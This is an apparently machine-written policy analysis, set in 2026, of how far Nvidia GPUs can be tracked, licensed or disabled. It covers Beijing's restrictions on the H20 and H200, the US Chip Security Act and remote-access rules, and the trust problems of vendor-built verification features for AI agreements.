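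Nvidia's software for dividing a GPU among several virtual machines already checks for a licence and reduces performance without one. This is a disclosed commercial control, and a customer who uses the whole GPU directly does not need the software.

Nvidia could also revoke a chip's certificate or make its attestation service fail the chip. The GPU would keep running, but customers who require a valid attestation would stop sending it their data. A cloud company that rents out GPUs for confidential work could quickly lose that business, while a Chinese company running its own models on chips it owns would barely be affected.

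### Requiring a fresh authorisation

A GPU could also require a recent authorisation from Nvidia or a government to start or keep running. CNAS proposed such an operating licence in 2024. The firmware would need to check the authorisation's signature and whether it has expired. The expiry check requires a clock or a counter that the owner cannot reset. No known Nvidia data-centre GPU needs such an authorisation today.

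Nvidia might be able to add a basic tracking or shut-off feature through a firmware update, but the owner would have to install it, and few Chinese companies would do so knowingly. The chip would also have to stop owners from going back to the older firmware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that the H100 appears to have this protection, but that it is probably not secure enough and new chips could be necessary.

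Disconnecting a GPU from the network makes an expiring licence more of a problem, because the chip stops working unless a new authorisation arrives. The operator would have to carry new authorisations into the building or obtain one that lasts for years. If the owner could not remove it, such a licence would therefore work better than a remote command against a secretive military data centre. For the same reason, Chinese officials should worry more about firmware they have already accepted than about the network connection.

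### Sending a covert command

A covert command would need a hidden function in the chip or its firmware and a way to reach it. Since the GPU has no internet connection of its own, the command would have to pass through the server's main processor, GPU driver or management controller. Nvidia could add the hidden function in an ordinary signed update, without a special circuit. Nobody has published evidence that any Nvidia chip contains such a function, and Nvidia repeated in December 2025 that its GPUs have no kill switches.

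Disconnecting a data centre from the internet would block a command sent from outside, but not a timer built into the chip or a trigger hidden in a file that an employee brings in. Someone planning to disable a Chinese military system would probably prefer these methods, because the most sensitive machines are the least likely to be online. But the designer would have to choose in advance when a timer goes off, and the chip might have a different owner by then.

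An attacker might also exploit a vulnerability to disrupt a GPU that has no kill switch. In July 2026 Nvidia published a warning about its DCGM Exporter, a program that collects monitoring data from GPUs. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reports that an outsider could overload the program without a password. This could crash the monitoring and perhaps slow AI work on the same server. Nvidia has fixed the flaw, and operators can also prevent such attacks by keeping the program off the public internet.

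### The B300s on a Chinese network

The same program, DCGM Exporter, let the private Israeli security company Lava find advanced American chips on Chinese internet addresses. The program publishes each GPU's model, unique number, temperature, memory use and workload on a web page meant for the operator's own staff. Lava scanned the internet four times between March and May 2026 and found more than 2,000 servers whose pages anyone could open without a password. The pages listed over 12,000 GPUs, worth an estimated $100 million.

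On 22 October Lava reported finding 32 Nvidia B300 GPUs at IP addresses in China, where Nvidia may not sell them without a US licence. Servers for these chips usually hold eight each, so the 32 may be in only four machines. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) says that Lava found a total of 4,724 Nvidia GPUs at Chinese addresses, including 374 from the Blackwell generation. Two weeks earlier, Help Net Security gave a count of only 1,967 for China. The two counts presumably used different scans or different ways of locating an address, but neither account explains the difference.

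The Information, an American technology publication, traced the addresses of the B300s to China Telecom, a state-owned carrier. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* described chips in the carrier's server racks. The published evidence does not establish this, because carriers provide internet addresses to their customers and the servers may belong to another company. Lava warned that traffic can pass through China while the hardware is elsewhere, and that its finding did not prove an export violation.

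A delay check could have tested part of this. If a server in Singapore had received a signed answer from one of the B300s within 5 milliseconds, the chip could not have been in mainland China. A slow answer would not have shown whether it was there. Still, the simplest explanation is that at least some of the chips were in China, since Taiwanese prosecutors had charged nine people in August over illegal exports of B300s there. Nvidia did not deny the finding but called the smuggling shown in recent court cases insignificant.

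Lava found the chips through an ordinary monitoring program whose page the operators had left open to the public internet. It did not need Nvidia's help, a secret key or a hidden radio. An intelligence agency could run the same search, probably more thoroughly, so a Chinese data centre that worries about American tracking should check its own settings before it looks for a backdoor. The discovery is also no evidence that Nvidia's chips secretly report their location, since anyone with access to such a function would not need to search for open pages.

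### What exists and what would need new chips

In the table below, "possible by update" means that Nvidia could add the function to chips already in use if their owners installed the update.

| Function | Present in shipped products | Possible by update | Needs new hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed proof of identity and firmware | Yes, from Hopper onwards; Fleet Intelligence uses it only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin | Probably, for Hopper chips in Fleet Intelligence | Probably, for equally strong proof on chips older than Hopper |
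| Operating data sent to Nvidia | Yes, if the operator installs and enrols the agent | Yes, from Ampere onwards | No |
| Rough location from delay | Yes, according to Nvidia, but with no published accuracy | Yes | Probably, to protect the key against a well-equipped laboratory |
| Withholding updates, licences or certificates | Yes | Not needed | No |
| Refusing to run without a fresh authorisation | None known | A basic version, perhaps | Probably, for a version the owner could not remove |
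| Covert shutdown command | None known | Yes, in principle, through signed firmware | Not necessarily |

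## How Beijing steered companies away from American AI chips (August 2025 to December 2026)

After the CAC summoned Nvidia, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying its AI chips and sometimes blocked the purchases, almost entirely in private. The CAC had announced its decision against Micron, but China has not published any rule against Nvidia's AI chips, so outsiders rely on news reports and on what Nvidia tells its investors. In those accounts, the government wanted to depend less on American technology, and there is little sign that it believed the chips already contained a kill switch.

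### Guidance and customs checks in 2025

The August 2025 advice against the H20 was private guidance, aimed especially at companies with government ties, according to Fortune (2025), which relayed reports by Bloomberg and the Financial Times. The number of sales it prevented is hard to estimate because American approvals were also slow. In Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on 27 August, the company said that some Chinese customers had licences for the H20 but that it had not shipped any chips under them. In November, chief financial officer Colette Kress said in Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that large orders had "never materialized". She attributed this to geopolitics and stronger competition in China.

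In September 2025 the CAC went further and told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to cancel their orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had designed for China, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*. This guidance was also private, but it was closer to an order than to advice. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips and had started testing them, according to Diena.lt's Lithuanian report *Kinija imasi veiksmų prieš JAV technologijų gigantę*. The same report says the instruction came after Chinese regulators had concluded that domestic processors performed about as well. Although the instruction came from a security regulator, that reason is industrial, because the performance of Chinese chips has no bearing on whether American ones have backdoors.

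Customs officers then helped enforce the guidance. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that they had stepped up checks on Nvidia chips at major ports.

Beijing also banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres in late 2025 to support domestic suppliers, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Reuters reported the ban that November and described it as government guidance. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case.

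### The handling of the H200

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, according to the Institute for Progress report *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*. Nvidia aimed to start shipping by mid-February and expected initial orders of 40,000 to 80,000 chips, according to the Reuters report *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (Newsmax, 2025).

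The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, and the industry ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many Nvidia H200 chips they needed. Two attendees said the officials were considering import limits tied to purchases of Chinese chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Geo News' *China limits access to Nvidia's H200 chips despite Trump's ban withdrawal* (2025) reported that buyers would also have to explain why Chinese suppliers could not meet their needs.

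In January 2026 Reuters reported that customs authorities had told import agents that the H200 could not enter China. No published rule backed the ban, and it did not last. In July officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of the chip for training AI models, but wanted them to favour Chinese processors for inference (running trained models). Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips.

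The first sizeable deliveries followed in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s. The NDRC had to approve every purchase. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing wanted most of them kept off the mainland and directed buyers to Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, two people told Reuters, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had by then received about 10,000 each, and smaller numbers had arrived through intermediaries.

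### Why licences and sales differ

From December 2025 to May 2026, Washington approved the sale of 879,000 chips to Chinese companies, which had sought 3.4 million. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) takes these figures, which include both the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X, from the House Foreign Affairs Committee. But none of the H200s had arrived by May, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). In July, an American trade official told the committee that very few had shipped.

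In its August filing, Nvidia (2026) told investors that it had made only a fraction of the shipments its licences allowed, and blamed Chinese government restrictions. Those shipments brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue for the quarter to 26 July, or under $890 million. But in November Kress, by then interim chief executive, reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter to 25 October, according to Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*.

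The two reports appear to conflict, but they cover different periods, and the August deliveries fell in the second. The amounts also look compatible with continued restrictions. Nvidia did not publish a price, but if an H200 cost $30,000, the sales would correspond to about 80,000 chips:

$2,400,000,000 ÷ $30,000 = 80,000

That would fit deliveries of about 10,000 each to several companies, with some left for smaller buyers or for use outside the mainland. It is only about 9% of the number Washington approved. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out that the $2.4 billion covers all licensed Hopper-generation products, so the real number of H200s may be lower. The $2.4 billion cannot include most of the Hong Kong stockpile, which would be worth about $18 billion at the same price.

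Even so, $2.4 billion in one quarter was almost the rate that Bloomberg analysts had thought possible if Beijing accepted the H200. Before the sales began, they had estimated that the chip could earn Nvidia $10 billion a year in China, according to *China rejecting Nvidia's H200 chips, pushing for self-reliance* (Eastland, 2025).

The August filing also reports revenue of $7.9 billion from China and Hong Kong for the quarter to July, far more than the licensed sales. This figure can mislead because Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where its direct customer has its headquarters, so the total can include chips that a Chinese company installed abroad. It also covers products other than data-centre chips.

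On 17 November Kress said that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, but gave no reason. The company was under heavy scrutiny in Washington at the time. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, said that China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped shipping, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Since the halt, Chinese restrictions alone cannot explain why the chips aren't arriving.

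### How much Chinese companies still depend on Nvidia

Chinese AI companies also use Nvidia chips that they rent abroad or buy from smugglers. The Institute for Progress, the Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that rented chips in foreign data centres supplied about 24% of these companies' computing power and smuggled chips about 22%, according to 정 (2026), in *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*. The Korean headline's figure of 46% for Chinese dependence on Nvidia is the sum of these two shares, and it understates that dependence because many of the companies also own Nvidia chips that they bought legally, including the H20.

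Researchers express such totals in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power. The institute expected Chinese companies to have 4.6 million by the end of 2026. Two writers at the newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated about 2.7 million and 2.8 million, one by counting chips and the other by estimating how much computing the companies' work requires. They compared results only after both had finished, but the second writer admits in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

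The share of rented computing power is also uncertain, but Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, gave a fairly similar estimate of roughly 30% in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch*. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access threatens this supply. The Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the time between its main models to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses access to computing power abroad.

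Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations accounted for nearly 300,000. A later Epoch AI analysis, listed in its *Geopolitics of AI*, compared customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but does not prove that every missing server contained restricted chips.

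Some of the demand comes from organisations close to the state. Reuters reviewed more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, contracts and other documents and found projects worth over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) that involved restricted Nvidia chips. The organisations behind them included local government ventures, state-owned engineering groups and universities, according to ChinaTechNews (2026). The total also covers buildings and power systems, and some of the projects were only plans, so the chips cost much less than $3.2 billion. Still, the documents suggest that public bodies wanted Nvidia chips despite official guidance.

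### Huawei as the alternative

Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative. In August 2025 the Chinese technology columnist Wang Xinxi claimed that the Ascend 910B already had more computing power than the H20, and that Chinese companies bought the H20 only because it moved data to and from memory faster and worked with Nvidia's CUDA software (Today Headline's *China fears Nvidia chips could track, trace and shut down its AIs*). If so, Huawei could plausibly replace the H20 for some work. The H200 is much harder to match. Feith, of the Hudson Institute think tank in Washington, reports that even Huawei's newer Ascend 950PR falls short of Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

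Huawei can compensate by linking many chips together. Wang of Hutong Research says Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system rivals one of Nvidia's Blackwell systems on some measures, but it costs about $8 million, which is too much for smaller companies. Each system also uses hundreds of scarce chips. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek must wait more than a year for the latest Chinese chips.

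Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, compared with 6.89 million from American companies. A B300 performs roughly two and a half times as many calculations per second as an H200, so the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong that Beijing was holding back equal about 240,000 B300s, which is more than Huawei's estimated output for the whole year.

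Because of this shortage, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland by the end of October 2026, around three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a less powerful Nvidia product that does not need an American licence, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Nvidia told partners that they might get only 5% to 10% of what they had requested, which gives buyers a reason to order more than they need. The RTX Pro 5500 performs about as well as the RTX Pro 6000D, which the CAC had told companies a year earlier not to buy.

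### What officials said in 2026

Chinese officials seem to have stopped mentioning backdoors in AI chips in 2026. In January Xi Jinping told senior officials to solve the "chokehold" problems holding back new industries. In April Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote about resisting blockades and obtaining technologies that China could not get by "asking, buying or pleading". Buckley and Barnes quote both men in *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal*. Chen's ministry had warned in July 2025 that foreign chips might contain backdoors, but in these passages he was worried about China being denied them.

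In response to American measures that November, China's commerce ministry publicly promised countermeasures to protect the country's sovereignty, security and development interests, and a foreign ministry spokeswoman asked for fair treatment of companies from every country. As quoted in the press, neither the ministry nor the spokeswoman alleged that the chips spied or shut down.

This does not amount to a retraction, because the CAC is not known to have cleared the H20 and Beijing has not publicly explained its limits on the H200. The NDRC and the industry ministry did not answer Reuters' questions about the limits, which Reuters attributed to concern about dependence on American technology.

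### Did Beijing believe in a kill switch?

If Beijing thought that Nvidia's chips already had a working kill switch, it should have worried most about the chips its critical systems depended on, and told their owners to isolate or replace them. It should also have been at least as strict with the H200 as with the H20. The ban in state-funded data centres and the stronger advice to government users partly fit this. But Beijing discouraged the weaker chips and later allowed in some of the stronger ones. This is roughly the opposite of what it should have done if it believed there was a kill switch, which would do more damage in a chip that China cannot replace.

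Keeping H200s in Hong Kong would not protect their owners from a remote shutdown either. Current and former officials from foreign governments told Buckley and Barnes anonymously that the Ministry of State Security, which has itself warned about foreign chips, has been helping companies smuggle advanced chips into China. These officials are not neutral, but their account is consistent with Chen's stated priorities.

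The security concern may still be sincere. Governments often tolerate risks they believe in when the alternative is too costly. American carriers, for example, still run Huawei equipment that the FCC called a threat in 2020. Chinese officials may also have intelligence they have not published.

The security argument is much stronger if Beijing feared a future cut-off, whether through an export ban, a refusal to supply updates or a new function in the firmware. Washington had reversed its policy on the H20 twice in 2025, and members of Congress wanted to make chips trackable. A government with this fear would limit its dependence on American chips without giving them up altogether. The reported preference for using H200s in training and Chinese chips for inference serves that aim rather well. A company that loses its chips during training can save its progress and continue later on other machines,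 but losing the chips used for inference would immediately stop a service that millions of people use.

The argument that industrial policy motivated the restrictions rests on how officials chose which chips to restrict. They reportedly compared the RTX Pro 6000D with Chinese processors before telling companies to cancel their orders, and asked H200 buyers why they could not use Chinese chips instead. The economic planners at the NDRC, not the CAC, approved H200 purchases. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Beijing was also considering up to $70 billion in incentives for its chip industry. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said China was rejecting the H200 to support Huawei, but he was defending the decision to sell it to China and relied on an unspecified news article, so his claim adds little evidence.

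The difficulty with this explanation is that Chinese manufacturers could already sell nearly everything they made, so blocking an H200 in 2026 deprived a Chinese AI company of computing power without necessarily earning Huawei another sale. The policy makes more sense as a long-term effort to build demand for Chinese chips. If companies expect American chips to remain scarce, they have a reason to rewrite their software for Huawei's processors, and chipmakers can build factories knowing they will have customers.

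Beijing probably made most of these decisions to reduce China's dependence on the United States, which serves both its security and its industry. Proof that Nvidia's chips had no backdoors would therefore not have been enough to open the Chinese market to the company, because Washington could still have stopped future shipments.

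## How chip tracking became American policy (May 2025 to December 2026)

When the CAC summoned Nvidia in July 2025, it cited American lawmakers' calls for trackable chips, which Congress had not yet acted on. By early December 2026, Congress was close to passing a chip-tracking bill, and Nvidia had announced that some foreign cloud companies would have to use its tracking software. Neither the bill nor Nvidia's rule requires a kill switch, but the bill does not clearly rule one out.

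### The first version of the Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate on 8 May 2025. A week later, Huizenga, Foster and six other House members introduced a similar bill, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

Cotton's bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip was in the wrong place or with the wrong user, or that someone had tampered with it. The department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and user.

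Cotton's bill ordered the department to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, and then to require any further measures it considered appropriate. Modifying a chip's functionality could mean slowing or disabling it. The bill did not include Foster's idea of preventing chips from starting without an American export licence. The CAC could have strengthened its case by citing the study, but it mentioned only the lawmakers' interest in tracking.

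### What the later text requires

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that it would cost the government about $12 million by 2031, too little to fund many inspectors.

On 28 June Huizenga proposed adding the Act to the House version of the annual defence bill. His text, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), requires every exported AI chip designed for data centres to have a "chip security mechanism". This must allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The Commerce Department can choose among four kinds of mechanism:

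- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's approved site;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation the department considers reliable;
- location checks based on a chip's communication with a trusted server at a known place;
- any other method that the department thinks can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

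The statements, which the bill calls "attestations", are promises by a company, unlike remote attestation, in which the chip itself signs the report. The department can also set different rules for different regions and companies. For example, it could accept a statement from a large American cloud company in Europe but demand location checks from a small reseller in Malaysia. The Act might therefore lead to much less electronic tracking than its supporters or Beijing expect.

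Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that smugglers can prepare for "periodic" inspections, so inspectors should arrive at random or at short notice. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes a prosecution in which the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels. Even on a surprise visit, an inspector who only counts boxes and reads labels might miss this, but a dummy server could not sign a reply with a real chip's key.

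The main changes since Cotton's bill give the department more time and more choice:

| | Cotton's bill, May 2025 | Huizenga's text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification within 180 days | A way to detect diversion within one year |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Compulsory for exporters within 180 days | The department may require them |
| Study of further measures | Due within one year | Due within two years |
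| After the study | The department must require the measures it considers appropriate | The department may require them |
| Disabling smuggled chips | The study must cover ways to modify their functionality | The study need not cover this |

The text makes no exception for chips that China buys legally, so it would also cover an H200 exported there under an American licence. If the department chose audits for these chips, Beijing would have to let auditors acceptable to Washington into Chinese data centres.

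### Whether the bill allows a kill switch

Huizenga's text says that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip work only in approved places. The clause does not forbid the department from requiring either one.

Other parts of the text leave some room for a kill switch. The later study can include any method the department thinks appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, and the department may then make "enhanced" mechanisms compulsory. The Act also leaves the department's existing export-control powers intact. An administration that wanted a kill switch could argue that the law permits one, although this would go against the clause's evident purpose. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the bill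 prohibits features that disable chips without due process. Neither Cotton's nor Huizenga's text contains such a prohibition, so CSIS may have been describing another draft.

Foster still wants stronger controls. In November 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a bill in the new year to require licences for operating advanced GPUs, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Under the bill, a chip would need a valid licence to connect. Foster has not published the details, but the plan resembles the operating licence CNAS proposed in 2024. His party will control the House from January 2027, which improves the bill's chances.

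### The industry's objections

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said in the November interview that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, as he recalled it, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

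Foster sponsors the bill, so he has an interest in this account. But it fits with Nvidia's announcement of its own location software three months before the association objected. The word "infeasible" was also hard to defend because the March version of the bill would have accepted an ordinary audit. "Untested" was fairer because Nvidia had not published an independent test of its location checks.

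CSIS objects that major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years, while Cotton's original bill allowed 180 days. Huizenga's text largely avoids this problem by allowing a year and not directing the department to require new hardware for location checks. If a chip did not reply to a location check, that would still prove little, because, as CSIS notes, many data centres have little or no internet connection and large operators leave some chips switched off.

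Some critics cited by CSIS argue that smugglers could use proxies to fake a chip's location. This would work against a system that relies only on internet addresses, but not against one that measures delay, because a proxy can only add delay.

Cost does not seem to be a serious obstacle. CSIS puts the firmware update at under $1 million and a worldwide network of 100 to 500 servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The largest network would cost about as much per year as 400 H200s at $30,000 each. Companies would also have to pay for audits, staff and investigations of failed checks, but CSIS does not estimate those costs.

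The strongest objection is that tracking could hurt sales, because a customer in Brazil or the Gulf may not want a chip that reports its location for the benefit of the US government. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, compares the bill to a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He also notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. But no American law required tracking then, and Beijing was discouraging purchases from Nvidia, so Huawei's growth is weak evidence of how buyers would react to tracking. The satellite precedent is more relevant, but satellite buyers could turn to European manufacturers, whereas non-American suppliers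 of advanced AI chips cannot yet meet demand.

### The Megaspeed affair

By autumn 2026 the bill's sponsors could cite several smuggling prosecutions. In March the Justice Department had charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Washington Examiner reports another case that month, against two Americans and a Chinese national, over 600 Nvidia chips worth $170 million. The 600 were probably servers, since about $283,000 each is roughly the price of an eight-chip server.

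Attention then turned to Megaspeed, a Singapore company and Nvidia customer under investigation for allegedly violating American export controls.

Nvidia's board began investigating whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang. He returned as chief executive after 11 days, with President Trump's help. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of having lied about what he knew about chips reaching China.

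The scandal concerned people and where the chips had gone, and nobody claimed that it had exposed a hidden function in Nvidia's products. But it helped the tracking bill, because Nvidia could no longer easily ask Congress to trust its checks on customers. Sponsors from both parties cited the scandal within days. The Democrats had also just won control of Congress, and their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, strongly supported the new limits.

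### The rule on remote access

On 16 November BIS issued a rule against Chinese companies using GPUs in other countries over the internet. Location checks cannot detect this practice, because the GPU may be where its export licence says it should be, such as in Malaysia.

According to The Vanguard USA (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give companies based in China, or in other countries on an American restricted list, more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies if their ultimate parent company is based there. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so the limit is equivalent to roughly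 750 of them:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is about 95 servers with eight chips each. The limit applies to the total across linked data centres, so a Chinese customer cannot avoid it by renting fewer chips in each.

The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of smuggling. American companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to TecnoAndroid, so these data centres have until 17 February 2027. The rule does not cover the systems that shops and social networks use to recommend products or posts.

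To enforce this rule, BIS needs to know who owns the companies renting the chips, so data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers' owners.

The next day, Guo called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promised steps to protect China's interests, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* quoted Chen Hong, a Chinese academic, who blamed the rule on domestic pressure and rivalry between American departments. Chen had some grounds for this, because BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed it to issue the rule.

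### Nvidia's tracking requirement

On 30 November, the day before Huang was due to face Congress, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia said this would "help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion" (as quoted in Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

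Nvidia said the software would let these companies prove the identity and location of their chips during BIS audits. The company said it would also keep checking customers' sites after delivery and apply the new remote-access rules worldwide. According to *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026), Nvidia also created the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to both Huang and the board.

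The requirement leaves large gaps. It does not apply to American cloud companies or to foreign companies that buy chips for their own use. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company did not say what would happen to a customer that refused. Nvidia could presumably stop supplying chips or support, but a company set up to smuggle chips might take the delivery and disappear. The requirement will therefore probably work better on established neoclouds that need more chips every year.

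### Whether the requirement fits Nvidia's denial

Reber's August 2025 denial ruled out backdoors, kill switches and spyware. Fleet Intelligence does not contradict the denial of backdoors or kill switches, because Nvidia has disclosed the software and the published agent cannot switch off a GPU.

The claim about spyware is harder to judge. Reber had defended Nvidia's monitoring software by saying that it worked with the user's knowledge and consent, and Nvidia's blog described its fleet software as "Opt-In". A neocloud that must install the software to keep its supplier still knows about it, but its consent means much less. The companies that rent the neocloud's GPUs did not agree to the requirement, even though the software reports how heavily the machines are working. Calling it spyware would be wrong, because Nvidia has disclosed what it collects, but Reber's argument from consent no longer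 works for these customers.

The requirement also gives Beijing a better argument than it had in 2025. Under pressure from Washington, Nvidia changed the terms on which foreign companies may use its chips, and it did not impose the same terms on American neoclouds. This supports the Chinese fear that the US government can influence what Nvidia does after a sale, but it is not evidence for the CAC's claim that the H20 had a backdoor.

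### The defence bill in December 2026

By July 2026, Senate leaders were planning to add the Chip Security Act and two related bills to their version of the defence bill, according to *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

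On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, accepted the three bills. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Eastland's sources said that the bills had changed little in the negotiations and that Congress would soon publish the final text. Both chambers still had to vote on it. Trump had not publicly endorsed the bills by mid-November, though his officials had added provisions on overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, had led a successful campaign to remove a different chip measure from the defence bill. This time the bills had got past the stage at which such measures are usually removed, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

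If Trump signed the Act in December 2026 with the deadlines in Huizenga's text, the Commerce Department would have until July 2027 to recommend mechanisms and until December 2027 to require them. The department would have until December 2028 to study stronger measures and until December 2030 to impose them. It could waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they unduly burdened American competitiveness.

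## What a vendor-built verification feature asks the other side to trust

The Chip Security Act concerns where American chips end up. If Washington and Beijing ever agreed to limit AI development, inspectors would also need to know what the chips were computing. The simplest method would be a vendor-built verification feature, a function the chip's maker designs to let outsiders check the chip's location or use. A Chinese data centre would then have to rely on an American product to show that it was obeying the rules.

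Suppose an agreement forbids training any model with more than 10^25 operations. A Chinese data centre declares 10,000 American GPUs and says that they only run finished models for customers. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is realistic for an H100, the site could reach the limit in about a month:

10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2,500,000 seconds ≈ 29 days

A verification feature could have each chip send American inspectors an hourly signed report of its identity, firmware and recent work. Nvidia's chips can already sign reports of their identity and firmware through remote attestation. Signed records of a chip's work are much less developed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, mentions a limited open-source version.

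China would fear that Washington could order the vendor to forge or withhold reports, read the work running on the chips, or shut them down. The inspectors would fear that the data centre's operator, which houses the machines, could try to falsify their reports.

### The factory key

Each chip signs with a secret key it receives during manufacture. If the vendor kept a copy, American officials could use it to sign a report of a forbidden training run that never happened. Someone with the copy and access to the data centre's network could also impersonate the chip and receive data meant only for it. The key alone would not let anyone stop the chip.

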